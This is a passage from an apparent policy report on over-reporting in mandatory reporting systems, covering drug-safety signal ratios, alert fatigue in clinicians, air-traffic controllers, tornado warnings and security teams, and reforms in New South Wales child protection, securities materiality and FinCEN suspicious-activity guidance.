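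The FDA's guidance isn't binding, and companies still have to deal with other countries' regulators. According to Pink Sheet's *IND Safety Reports*, companies welcomed the trigger approach but complained that parts of the guidance contradicted international regulators. The FDA has also changed how it receives the reports. Sponsors used to send PDF files, which the agency found slow to review and track. Since April 2026, they have had to submit the reports to the FDA's database, under a policy described by Eglovitch (2024) in *FDA shifts IND safety reporting over to FAERS in finalized guidance*.

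### What a count of reports leaves out

The databases for marketed drugs have no placebo group. By 12 July 2026, the European database held 52,257 reports on doxorubicin, a cancer drug, and 31,049 on the related drug epirubicin, according to *Comparative Pharmacovigilance Analysis of Selected Cardiotoxicity Signals Associated with Doxorubicin and Epirubicin*. Doxorubicin may be more dangerous, or doctors may give it to more people. The reports aren't enough to tell, because they don't include the number of people who took each drug without problems.

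Many of the reported events would also have happened without the drug. Millions of people take common medicines, and some of them will have a stroke in any given week. Duplicates and loose coding add to the noise. A patient, her doctor and the manufacturer may all report the same illness. *Postvaccine Hepatitis Reports More Often Serious in Children vs Adults* (McCormick, 2026) describes a VAERS study that counted any report coded as "hepatitis", whether or not a doctor had confirmed the diagnosis.

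Publicity can outweigh all of these. In 2007 the manufacturer of Eltroxin, a thyroid drug, changed the tablets sold in New Zealand but kept the same active ingredient. The national reporting centre had received 14 reports about the drug in 30 years. After heavy media coverage, it received more than 1,400 in 18 months (Faasse, Cundy and Petrie, 2009, *Thyroxine: Anatomy of a Health Scare*). Few of the people who reported did so out of fear of a penalty, and most probably had the symptoms they described.

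### Most reactions go unreported

Despite the volume, the databases contain only a small part of the adverse reactions patients have. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the reactions researchers found with those that had been reported. In the median study, 94% had gone unreported. The studies used very different methods and are now old, so the exact figure may not hold today. But in half of them the rate was between 82% and 98%, which leaves little doubt that most reactions went unreported.

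Fear can also contribute to under-reporting. In *Knowledge, Attitude, Practice, and Barriers Toward Pharmacovigilance*, a survey of pharmaceutical sales and marketing staff in Saudi Arabia, 38% worried that reporting a reaction could harm their career or job security. About 47% didn't know of the national reporting system or how to use it, and 45% said they lacked the time. Fear can lead to too many reports or too few, depending on whether people expect to be punished for staying silent, as sponsors of American trials do, or for reporting, as some of these employees do.

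### Finding a signal by counting

Analysts can learn something even from incomplete and noisy reports by comparing them. To investigate whether a drug causes liver failure, for example, they usually start by sorting every report in the database into four groups.

| | Liver failure | Any other event |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on this drug | a = 40 | b = 1,960 |
| Reports on all other drugs | c = 2,500 | d = 497,500 |

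Liver failure makes up 2% of the reports on this drug and 0.5% of the reports on other drugs. The reporting odds ratio compares the two:

ad / bc = (40 × 497,500) / (1,960 × 2,500) = 4.1.

A ratio of 1 would mean that liver failure is no more common among this drug's reports than among the others. Because 40 is a fairly small number, analysts also calculate a 95% confidence interval, here 3.0 to 5.6, and commonly treat the result as a signal if the lower end is above 1. A signal is only a reason to investigate. It doesn't show that the drug makes liver failure four times as likely, since nobody knows how many people took it.

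The other reports are an imperfect substitute for the missing placebo group. The ratio can also stay accurate when many reactions go unreported. If doctors report only a tenth as many reactions to this drug, a and b shrink by the same factor, which cancels out. If they report liver failure more readily than headaches whatever the drug, a and c grow by the same factor, which also cancels out. The ratio is distorted only when people are especially likely or unlikely to report a particular event with a particular drug.

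### How extra reports hide or create a signal

The table below starts from the same invented drug and changes the reports in several ways.

| Situation | a | b | c | d | Ratio | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reports | 40 | 1,960 | 2,500 | 497,500 | 4.1 | 3.0–5.6 |
| People report a tenth as much of everything | 4 | 196 | 250 | 49,750 | 4.1 | 1.5–11 |
| 6,000 extra headache reports on this drug | 40 | 7,960 | 2,500 | 497,500 | 1.0 | 0.7–1.4 |
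| 5,000 extra liver failure reports on another drug | 40 | 1,960 | 7,500 | 497,500 | 1.4 | 0.99–1.9 |
| A harmless drug | 10 | 1,990 | 2,500 | 497,500 | 1.0 | 0.5–1.9 |
| The harmless drug after a liver scare | 40 | 1,990 | 2,500 | 497,500 | 4.0 | 2.9–5.5 |

When all reporting falls to a tenth, the ratio stays the same but becomes far less certain. So a general increase in reporting helps the analyst, even if the drug didn't cause most of the newly reported events.

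In the third row, a television programme about headaches prompts 6,000 patients to report them. All 40 reports of liver failure are still in the database, but they are now a much smaller share of the drug's reports, so the signal disappears. In the fourth row, a scandal over a different drug makes liver failure look common across the database, and the signal narrowly fails the usual test. Analysts can sometimes recover a hidden signal by removing the drug or event that is hiding it, but only if they first suspect that drug or event.

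The last row shows the opposite error. News coverage leads doctors to report 30 cases of liver failure they would otherwise have attributed to something else, which makes a harmless drug look almost as bad as the dangerous one. Reporting each of the original 10 cases four times would have the same effect. An analyst reading the 40 reports might well notice the duplicates, but would find it much harder to recognise the effect of the publicity.

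Analysts can read 40 reports but not all 502,000, so a computer does the first round of sorting, and the strength of any one report hardly matters at that stage. Trial investigators have to review each urgent report they receive, so every extra one takes up more of their time. More reports can therefore help people who count them first but overwhelm people who read them one by one.

This also makes it seem more sensible to require manufacturers to report events with marketed drugs whatever the cause, even though the rule guarantees many uninformative reports. If companies could omit events they considered unrelated to the drug, they might omit the ones nobody yet suspected, and no ratio could make up for the missing reports.

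In October 2026 the US health department announced a plan that includes reimbursing doctors who report suspected vaccine side effects (Alvarado, 2026, *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting*). Paying doctors for their time should bring in some of the missing cases. If reports of every kind of side effect rise by the same proportion, the ratios will stay the same and become more precise. If the extra reports are mostly about whatever condition is in the news for a particular vaccine, the payments could produce a false signal like the one in the last row of the table.

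## Do people stop responding after false alarms?

Weak reports can do harm even if their readers stay attentive, because the readers run out of time. After enough false alarms, people may also stop responding even when they have time, as in the fable of the boy who cried wolf. If that happens at child-abuse hotlines, hiring more staff won't fully solve the problem.

When people stop responding after false alarms, it is usually called alert fatigue, but the term is used for at least three different things. A nurse may stop believing a heart monitor because it has been wrong so often (disbelief). She may still believe it but have more alarms than she can attend to (overload). Or she may know that 95% of the alarms are false, glance at the patient and sensibly carry on with her work (triage). The government in Takáts's model practises triage, investigating less because it correctly judges that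 a report carries little information.

A count of ignored alerts can't separate the three, but an experimenter can, by changing one thing at a time.

| What the experimenter does | Disbelief | Overload | Triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends more alerts, with the same share true | No change | Response falls | No change while there is time to check them |
| Makes more alerts false, but sends the same number | Response falls | No change | Response falls only if an alert is no longer worth acting on |
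| States each alert's true probability, and a run of false alarms then happens by chance | Response falls | No change | No change |

The right fix depends on why a nurse ignores alarms. Telling her to take every alarm seriously might help if she distrusts the monitor too much. But if she is triaging well, the same advice will take her away from patients who need her.

### Learning to distrust an alarm

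The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz published an early series of experiments on false alarms in his 1984 book *Cry Wolf*. He threatened volunteers with an electric shock and studied how a false alarm affected their reaction to the next threat. In one design, participants received three successive warnings before the shock and had three minutes to protect themselves. Most of those who protected themselves did so at the first warning. People who act that early take unnecessary precautions in every false alarm, including those that would be called off before a more patient person acted. Breznitz also tried to separate fear from protective action, since someone can feel less afraid of a second warning and still take cover.

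*Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) measured how closely people match their responses to an alarm's reliability. The researchers gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded at roughly the rate the alarms were true, so an alarm that was right half the time got a response about half the time. The rest responded to almost all of the alarms or almost none.

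Matching the response rate to the share of true alarms is usually a poor strategy. Suppose a student can't tell which alarms are true, and a needless response is as bad as a missed emergency. If 75% of the alarms are true and she responds to 75% of them, she makes the right choice 62.5% of the time. If she responded to all of them, she would be right 75% of the time. Under the threshold rule, she should respond to all such alarms or none, depending on how bad each kind of error is, so some of the 10% at the extremes may have made better decisions than the students who matched.

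In his dissertation, *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, Bliss (1993) reported that an alarm's urgency and the difficulty of the main task had only modest effects on how often students responded.

Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, came closer to separating disbelief from triage. In each of 100 rounds, students could pay to avoid a possible loss of 100 tokens. In some groups protection cost 75 tokens, so it was worth buying only when the chance of a loss was at least 75%. Some students saw that chance, while others saw only advice to pay or to take the risk. The advice was always the best available and the rounds were independent, so a recent false alarm was no reason to ignore it. Yet the cry-wolf effect was stronger among students who saw only the advice. Students who saw an 80% chance of a loss would expect no loss one time in five, but those told only to pay may have thought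 the adviser was wrong when no loss came.

Losing some trust can also be the right response to false alarms. Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2024), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, had members of the British public decide how much to pay for protection against extreme weather over ten imaginary seasons. About 57% of warnings were false in the group with the most false alarms, compared with 28% in the group with accurate forecasts. People in the false-alarm group paid less for protection after a warning, which was reasonable because their forecasts had overstated the danger. The false alarms had a small effect compared with the probability stated in each forecast, which people kept using despite its poor record.

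### When people can check for themselves

Someone who doubts an alarm can often check it instead of ignoring it. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006), Dixon, Wickens and McCarley asked 32 students to keep a moving target centred with a joystick while watching a gauge that was hard to read. In half of the 80 trials, the gauge failed by leaving its safe range, and the student had to press a key. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms. The last group's alarm was never false but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

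The researchers distinguished compliance, which is acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which is not checking the gauge when the alarm is silent. One might expect false alarms to reduce only compliance and misses to reduce only reliance.

Misses damaged only reliance. Students whose alarm often missed failures kept an eye on the gauge, and their joystick work suffered, but when the alarm sounded they responded in about 0.4 seconds, as fast as students with the perfect alarm. The group with many false alarms took 1.7 seconds, while students with no alarm took 0.9 seconds in the same trials. The false-alarm group was also worse at telling real failures from normal readings than students with no alarm.

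However, they didn't stop responding. They reported 93% of the failures that the alarm correctly announced and went along with only 35% of the false alarms, so they were evidently checking the gauge. Most of the delay of a second or so came from this checking. Their behavior was closer to triage than to that of the villagers in the fable, who stay at home, but they were still worse off than with no alarm.

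False alarms seemed to damage reliance too. This group's alarm never missed a failure, so the students could safely have ignored the gauge whenever the alarm was silent. But even during silent periods, they did worse at the joystick task than the perfect-alarm group. Dixon and colleagues suggest that obvious mistakes may lower trust in a system as a whole. Each group had only about eight students, though, and other experiments had different results. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, a study of student pilots by Wickens and Colcombe, more false alerts lowered compliance but improved the pilots' other work. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues found that false alarms did not affect what people did when they received no warning.

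### Doctors and their reminders

When a doctor prescribes a drug, her software may warn that the patient is allergic to it or takes another medicine that interacts with it. Doctors dismiss most of these warnings. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) reports that earlier studies found dismissal rates from 49% to 96%. Many dismissals are justified because the doctor has information that the software lacks, but some have led to serious harm or death.

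Ancker and colleagues looked for the causes in the records of 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York City between 2010 and mid-2013. The clinicians received about 326,000 drug alerts and nearly 1.3 million reminders about care such as vaccinations and screening tests. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

Clinicians who received more reminders per visit were less likely to accept any one of them, with a 30% drop in likelihood for each additional reminder. The typical clinician saw 3.2 reminders per visit and accepted 19% of them, or about 0.62. With 4.2 reminders and a 30% lower rate, the same clinician would accept about 0.57. If the relationship is causal, the extra reminder would achieve nothing, because it would reduce acceptances of the others by slightly more than it added.

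Repetition also mattered. About a quarter of reminders repeated one the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. For every 5-percentage-point rise in this share, the likelihood of acceptance fell by 10%. Clinicians may have stopped believing the reminders, but they may just as well have been triaging them. If a patient refused a flu vaccine in October, her doctor has good reason to dismiss the same reminder in November. Clinicians dismissed 88% of repeats of reminders they had dismissed the first time, compared with 52% of repeats of those they had accepted. The researchers did not judge which dismissals were correct, so the records can't show which explanation is right.

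There was little sign that clinicians dismissed alerts simply because they were exhausted. Those who saw more patients in a year were no more likely to dismiss them, although a yearly total is a crude measure of how tired someone is at a given moment. Clinicians also didn't generally lose interest in a new reminder as the months passed. Only one of the six reminders that the researchers could follow from launch showed an early peak and then a decline. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and many patients may already have been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season.

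Other studies have mixed results. Ancker and colleagues cite a review that found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share that doctors dismissed. They also cite a study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. In a randomised trial of public-health messages, each extra message per week lowered the odds that people remembered a message's content by 41%. That trial is good evidence of overload because the researchers controlled the number of messages, though people may act on a message and later forget it.

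Recent reviews of hospital alerts are more pessimistic, but much of their evidence can't distinguish the mechanisms. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, found mainly negative effects in 30 of 48 studies of alerts, positive effects in 14 and mixed effects in 4. In some hospitals, staff had deliberately switched alarms off. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, another 2026 review, describes a British study in which nurses with more than 20 alerts per shift dismissed more of them than nurses with fewer than 10. The nurses with more alerts also said they had become less vigilant. But they may have had sicker patients or less useful alerts, so the comparison doesn't show that the number of alerts was the cause.

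One clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* reported no fatigue, because the alerts were too poor for staff to rely on. An administrator who judged the alerts by asking staff how tired they were of them would wrongly conclude that they were working well on that ward.

### Air-traffic controllers

The clearest evidence against the cry-wolf effect comes from air-traffic control. When two aircraft seem likely to pass too close, software alerts the controller. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar records around 497 such alerts at five American control centres. They counted a change in an aircraft's path as a response. They found that 47% of the alerts were false, but controllers at centres with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones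 and no more likely to ignore them. Aircraft at those centres also lost safe separation no more often.

The controllers were already watching the radar, so they often acted before the alert sounded. The alert was a backup, and a false one gave them little information that they couldn't see for themselves. They were also trained professionals responsible for hundreds of lives. With only five centres to compare, the study could have missed a modest effect, but it would probably have detected a large one.

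Air traffic controllers put up with many useless alerts. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts for en route aircraft and 91% of warnings that an aircraft was too low were nuisance alerts. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) studied West African airspace where controllers received 315 conflict alerts in 11 months. It raises the concern that false alerts could discredit other warnings that use the same sound, which would resemble signal dilution.

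### Tornado warnings

About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning that no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force. Unlike controllers, most residents can't check the danger until it is very close.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared tornadoes across the United States from 1986 to 2004. Tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher share of false warnings, other things being equal. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. They also concluded that the weather service couldn't reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, because the casualties added by false alarms would roughly offset those prevented by better detection.

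Deaths are a better measure than what people say they would do, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the victims had ignored a warning. Areas with many false alarms may also be dangerous for reasons the statistics didn't capture.

Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked residents within a month of a storm what they had done. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter, but they didn't think they had more false alarms. About 65% of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, and people's ratings didn't predict whether they took shelter. This is puzzling if people fail to shelter because they disbelieve the warnings. They may learn from experience without being able to put it into words, or something else about those counties may make people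 less likely to shelter.

A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern states and found no such effect. Neither a county's actual share of false alarms nor its number of warnings predicted whether people had protected themselves. People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have done so. However, the average respondent lived in a county where about 87% of warnings were false, and about 30% of respondents lived in counties where all of them were. Because counties differed so little, the study was a weak test of whether a rise from, say, 50% to 75% would matter.

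Studies of Japanese floods conflict too. In *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings*, a survey of 997 people in Kyushu, those who thought false alarms were common were less likely to evacuate. Part of this link could come from people who stayed at home and later blamed the warnings to excuse it. *Causal effects of perceived false alarm ratio on flood protective actions* compared otherwise similar residents of Chiba during a 2023 storm and found that believing false alarms were common had no significant effect on any kind of protective action. That survey had only 419 respondents, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

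Part of the disagreement may come from what people count as a false alarm. A forecaster counts any warning without a tornado, but a resident who saw the sky turn black may think the warning was justified. In Trainor and colleagues' survey, many people volunteered a view on whether the forecaster was to blame. Most respondents in Kyushu counted a warning as correct if the river reached a dangerous level, even if it didn't flood.

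People may also be glad that an alarm was false. In the southeastern surveys, relief and gratitude rose after false alarms while anger hardly changed. About 58% of respondents said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to the next warning, though 44% also said it would make them more critical. In Kyushu, perceived false alarms were less strongly linked to staying put among people who felt positive about them.

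A frightening false alarm may leave people anxious rather than numb. After officials mistakenly warned Hawaii of an incoming missile in 2018, researchers analysed more than a million tweets and found that many people stayed anxious after learning there was no missile, according to UCI News. But there was no second false alert, so we don't know how they would have responded to one.

Feedback on whether an alarm was right probably matters too. In most of the laboratory studies, participants saw the outcome after each decision. No official tells residents that a tornado warning was false, so their estimates of the false alarm rate can stay wrong for years. But feedback alone doesn't produce a cry-wolf effect, since controllers didn't show one even though they can see on the radar within minutes whether an alert was right. Feedback seems to do more damage when people have only the alarm's record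 to go on.

### Security teams

Large companies employ analysts in security operations centres to investigate alerts from software that looks for hackers. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), a review of 119 publications, cites measurements from one centre where about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks.

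Suppose a centre with that rate receives 10,000 alerts a day and an analyst needs five minutes for each. Checking them all would take more than 100 analysts, each working an eight-hour shift, and would find one alert linked to an attack. A centre with ten analysts must leave about nine in ten alerts uninvestigated, however attentive its staff are and however much they trust the alerts. Sensible analysts will respond to this overload with triage.

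Analysts may not choose well which alerts to ignore. Ndichu and colleagues describe analysts who skim for alerts that the software has labelled severe, or write rules that hide whole categories of alerts. An attacker who triggers only low-severity alerts can then go unnoticed. The review proposes measuring fatigue by the share of alerts that nobody investigates, the share of harmless alerts that analysts wrongly call malicious, and the decline in analysts' accuracy during a shift. Only the last comes close to measuring exhaustion. The evidence for this decline comes mostly from analysts' own accounts, and the reviewers found few studies of any kind in working security centres.

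### From one person to an agency

If a recipient of mandatory reports behaved like Bliss's students, signal dilution would be worse than a staff shortage alone could make it. The reporter originally files 10,800 reports, of which 900 are true. Even with enough staff to investigate every report, a recipient that matched its response rate to the reports' precision would investigate a random 8.3% of them and find 75 real cases. After the reporter lowers her threshold, the recipient would investigate 2.4% of 40,580 reports and find about 24 real cases, whereas investigating all of them would find 980.

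Unlike Bliss's students, agencies usually have rules that limit how much one person's disbelief can affect the response. A child-abuse hotline worker has to apply written criteria to each call, and the law or her supervisor may require a visit even if she doubts the caller. An agency also has records from thousands of cases, so it can learn that one kind of report is usually weak without discounting the rest. The laboratory study of whistleblowing is a closer match, since its prosecutors became less responsive when unfounded reports increased, but they too were individuals deciding alone. An engineer who approves an AI agent's requests all day is probably more like Bliss's students than a state agency is.

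Queues of reports cause harm whatever staff believe about the reports, as they did at Pennsylvania's hotline and Italy's intelligence unit. A study of how individuals respond to alarms would not detect this harm.

Staff turnover could reduce disbelief, because new caseworkers haven't experienced the earlier false alarms. But experienced colleagues may pass on their scepticism, and an agency can also build it into its rules. If a security team hides a category of alert, or a hospital ward switches off an alarm, new employees won't receive those warnings, even if they would have trusted them. Such a rule can remain in place after the people who wrote it have left and the reasons for it no longer apply.

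Researchers could test for disbelief inside an agency by comparing how the same caseworkers handle similar reports after a run of unfounded cases and after a run of confirmed ones. To test for overload, they could compare busy weeks with quiet ones. More staff would probably help if caseworkers investigated less thoroughly only in busy weeks. If they were less thorough after unfounded cases even in quiet weeks, the agency would have a problem with disbelief, which more staff couldn't fix.

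## What has reduced over-reporting, and at what cost?

One way to reduce reporting is to raise the level of harm or suspicion that triggers the duty to report. The Australian state of New South Wales did this for child abuse in 2010. Reports to its hotline fell by a third in the first year, but caseworkers visited fewer children. By the early 2020s, caseworkers were receiving more reports than before the reform.

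### Raising the threshold in New South Wales

After two children died in 2007, New South Wales held the Wood Inquiry, a public inquiry which found that staff spent much of their time on less serious reports and often closed cases without finding out how the child was. On 24 January 2010 the state raised the threshold for reporting from "risk of harm" to "risk of significant harm". Reporters also got an interactive online guide to help them decide whether to call the hotline, according to the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a national statistics agency. The police and the health, education and family services departments each set up a Child Wellbeing Unit. A teacher worried about a less serious case could ask the education unit for advice, and new referral services could find help for the family.

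The reform was therefore meant to raise reporters' thresholds, make the legal line clearer and give reporters an alternative to calling the hotline. According to the NSW Ombudsman's *Keep Them Safe?* (2011), reports to the hotline fell by 33% in the first year, and the number that hotline staff passed on to local teams fell by 53%. The number with the highest urgency rating rose by 3%. This suggests that most of the reports no longer being made were less serious, although the rating depends on what the caller says.

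With half as many reports to handle, caseworkers should have been able to visit more children. The table compares the reports local teams received before the reform, just after it and more recently. The 2010 figures cover only about eleven months.

| | 2006–07 | 2010 | 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports passed to local teams | 201,208 | 95,491 | 228,347 |
| Children in those reports | 102,098 | 59,558 | 112,592 |
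| Children a caseworker assessed in person | 18,140 | 12,743 | about 27,800 |
| Share of children assessed in person | 18% | 21% | 25% |

Fewer reports did not automatically lead to more investigations. Caseworkers assessed about a quarter fewer children in 2010 than in 2006–07, even after an adjustment for the missing weeks. The child protection department was still trying to explain the drop in assessments. Staff may have recorded fewer of their visits, or the remaining cases may have been harder and taken longer.

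The drop in reports also happened only once. The state had expected early help for families to keep reducing the number of serious cases, but *Keep Them Safe Outcomes Evaluation* (valentine, Cassells and colleagues, 2014) found that reports stayed roughly level after the first fall and then rose slightly. Reports so minor that they needed no response increased substantially, although the reform was meant to divert them. Some reporters called even when the online guide advised against it. Others reported the same child several times because they believed that enough reports would get the case over the threshold.

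The guide caused some of this trouble because it advises people to report borderline cases, while hotline staff apply a different test. A teacher can follow the guide and still have her report rejected. Valentine and colleagues think it is probably better to report borderline cases, but they found that the mismatch frustrated reporters and encouraged them to try again.

### Why the reports came back

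The hotline received 426,138 reports in the year to June 2024, according to the NSW Department of Communities and Justice's *Quarterly report on services for children and young people*. In the next quarter, 58% of reports met the higher threshold, 31% didn't and staff classified the rest as "other". The department's head had earlier told SBS, an Australian broadcaster, that 49% of cases over two years were not serious enough for a child protection response. So reporters may have become better at judging which cases to report, or hotline staff may have become more willing to accept reports.

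Repeat reports explain part of the increase. Local teams received about 1.6 reports for each reported child in 2010 and 2.0 in 2022–23. If the ratio had stayed at 1.6, they would have received about 48,000 fewer reports in 2022–23, more than a third of the increase since 2010. The rest of the increase came from more children being reported. The figures don't show whether more children were in danger, or whether people had become more alert to abuse or more afraid of staying silent.

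A shortage of caseworkers can increase the number of reports as well as the backlog, because people probably report some children again when nobody acts on the first report. The NSW Ombudsman's *No capacity to allocate*, published in February 2026, describes staff repeatedly closing reports about children who are then reported again. In 2024–25, the state's child protection department closed 65% of the 244,710 reports that met the threshold because it had no caseworker available.

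These closures leave many serious cases unexamined. Caseworkers confirmed harm or a risk of harm for 48% of the children they visited in 2022–23. Nearly 85,000 reported children got no visit. If the rate among them were only a quarter as high, or 12%, about 10,000 of them would have been harmed or at risk. These children were reported, so they aren't misses in the sense used so far, but the result for them is much the same.

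Sorting reports also takes time that could go to visits. The Audit Office of NSW's *Oversight of the child protection system* found that at least five caseworkers and managers assessed each report at a desk before anyone decided whether to visit. The department then set a target for the number of children its staff saw. Nearly half of the surveyed staff who helped choose cases told the NSW Ombudsman that the target led some colleagues to pick cases that would raise the count, such as large families, over cases where children were most at risk.

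Many families below the new threshold went to early-intervention services. valentine and colleagues count this as a success, because some of these families would otherwise have received no support. But many of the services didn't feel confident about helping families who faced violence, addiction and mental illness all at once, and they worried that children would come to harm in their care. The higher threshold moved some of the risk from the department to organisations with less power to act on it.

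### Reporting what matters to the recipient

A threshold can also depend on how much the recipient would care about a fact. American securities law calls this threshold materiality. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), shareholders complained that a company had left facts out of a document asking for their votes on a merger. A lower court had treated a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder might consider it important. The Supreme Court instead required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important.

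The Court reasoned that if companies could be liable for leaving out minor facts, managers might defensively bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information". In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Court added that the importance of an event that may never happen depends on both its probability and its size. Under this test, a 2% chance of bankruptcy may be material when a 50% chance of a small repair bill is not.

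This fits the threshold rule better than a phrase like "reason to suspect", which concerns only the probability. However, a company's lawyer still has to guess what a court will later consider important, and the company is much more likely to be sued for leaving something out than for including too much. The standard therefore allows honest companies to leave out trivia, but they still have a reason to include it.

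The European Commission proposed a similar change for data breaches in November 2025. Under the EU's data protection law, an organisation that loses personal data must tell a regulator within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The proposal would require a notice only if the breach is likely to create a high risk, and would allow 96 hours to send it. The European Parliament and the member states must agree before the change can take effect, so there are no results yet.

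Regulators would hear about fewer small breaches, including some that together might reveal a careless company. But existing law also requires organisations to record every breach. If that duty stays, a regulator with a reason to look could still ask for the record, so the missing notices would do less harm. By contrast, a teacher who decides not to report a bruise usually leaves no such record.

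### Making silence safer for banks

American regulators have tried to make banks less afraid of not filing. In October 2025, FinCEN (2025) and four other financial regulators answered some of banks' common questions about SARs. They said deposits near $10,000 don't require a SAR unless the bank has some reason to think the customer is trying to avoid a cash report. If the restaurant owner who deposited $9,500 three times takes in about that much on busy days, his bank doesn't have to report him.

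In the guidance, FinCEN also says that banks don't have to review a customer separately after each SAR to see whether the suspicious activity has continued, provided that their ordinary monitoring would reasonably pick it up. Banks had been doing these reviews because they thought they were required. That belief grew out of FinCEN's proposal in 2000 that, as a rule of thumb, banks report continuing suspicious activity at least every 90 days. A frightened bank may well treat any regulator's suggestion as a rule, so new guidance can increase reporting even if it imposes no new duties.

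The regulators also said that no rule requires a bank to write down why it did not file. In Takáts's model, only the cost of filing stops a bank from reporting unsuspicious transfers. If a bank had to write a memo whenever it didn't file, and the memo took half as long as a report, the extra cost of filing would be halved. In the earlier worked example, the largest fine that avoids indiscriminate reporting would then fall from about 19,700 times the filing cost to about 9,900.

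But a memo can protect the bank. An examiner who reads it can see what the analyst knew at the time, and is less likely to blame her because the customer later turned out to be a criminal. Without a memo, the examiner has little except the outcome to judge her by. FinCEN leaves the choice to the bank and says that a short statement is usually enough. Banks should probably write a few lines on close cases and nothing on obvious ones, since the obvious ones would have accounted for most of the work under the old habit.

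It is too early to tell whether the guidance has reduced filings. FinCEN's count of 4.8 million SARs covers a fiscal year that ended nine days before the guidance came out. The guidance says it doesn't change the law or what examiners expect, so a cautious bank may change nothing until after an examination.

A larger change would affect the penalties. In April, FinCEN (2026) proposed new rules for banks' anti-money-laundering programmes. In the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that Washington had asked banks to measure success by "the volume of paperwork". The proposal would stop examiners from replacing a bank's reasonable judgement about risk with their own. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's newsletter, *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), the Federal Reserve published a matching proposal in July to concentrate on "significant or systemic" failures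 rather than isolated or technical ones. The rules were still proposals in late October 2026.

If examiners apply these rules as written, a bank with sound monitoring would have little to fear from one missed launderer, but a bank that neglected its monitoring could still face a heavy fine. That would reduce the pressure to file on everything while still giving banks a reason to monitor. But "systemic" is as vague as "suspicious". A bank might treat a serious failure as an isolated one and spend less on monitoring, or it might fear that an examiner will treat ten isolated misses as systemic. In August 2026, FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services after years of poor monitoring, which it presumably could have done under either version of the rules.

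Morrison Foerster also describes a more limited way to cut reports, which is to shrink the area where they are required. An order for the area near the Mexican border requires money-transfer firms and similar businesses to report cash transactions of $1,000 to $10,000. When FinCEN renewed the order in September 2026, it dropped counties in California and Arizona, and in Texas and New Mexico it replaced whole counties with particular zip codes. Firms outside the remaining areas no longer have to file these reports, but launderers may be able to avoid being reported by driving to a nearby zip code that the order doesn't cover.

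### Charging for false reports

Governments rarely charge or penalize reporters for false alarms. FinCEN charges nothing to file a SAR, so the filing fee that Takáts recommends remains untested there. Laws against deliberately false child-abuse reports don't apply to a teacher who reports a bruise out of fear, and Iowa's penalty for repeated meritless reports is too narrow to affect most reporters.

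Many American cities fine burglar alarm owners after several false alarms in a year. This is easier to justify than fining teachers for mistaken reports, because police can usually tell within minutes whether anyone has broken in. Owners also want protection from burglars, so they have a reason to repair their alarms and keep them on. A teacher gains little personally from reporting, so a fine may lead her to stop.

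A fine for every unsubstantiated child-abuse report would also punish people who were right. If investigators recognised only half of the real cases, as in the earlier example, about one in four of the people fined would have reported real abuse. The risk of being wrongly fined would be greatest for people reporting the cases that are hardest to confirm, such as those involving babies who can't say what happened.

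A refundable deposit has the same weakness. Suppose a bank paid a $50 deposit with each SAR and got it back if an investigator used the report. Since banks rarely learn whether a SAR was useful, the deposit would work mostly as a flat fee. A flat fee avoids arguments over which reports were true, but it discourages useful reports along with useless ones.

In the laboratory study of whistleblowing, protection worked better when it covered only employees whose reports of fraud an investigation confirmed than when it covered everyone who reported. Those employees knew whether they had seen fraud, but a nurse who suspects abuse usually doesn't know whether it happened. Under the same rule, her protection would depend on whether an investigator could prove it.

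Texas and Arkansas used a milder deterrent when they banned anonymous child-abuse calls, and referrals fell. Having to give a name makes calling riskier for malicious callers, but also for honest neighbours who are afraid of the family next door.

### Grading and summarising

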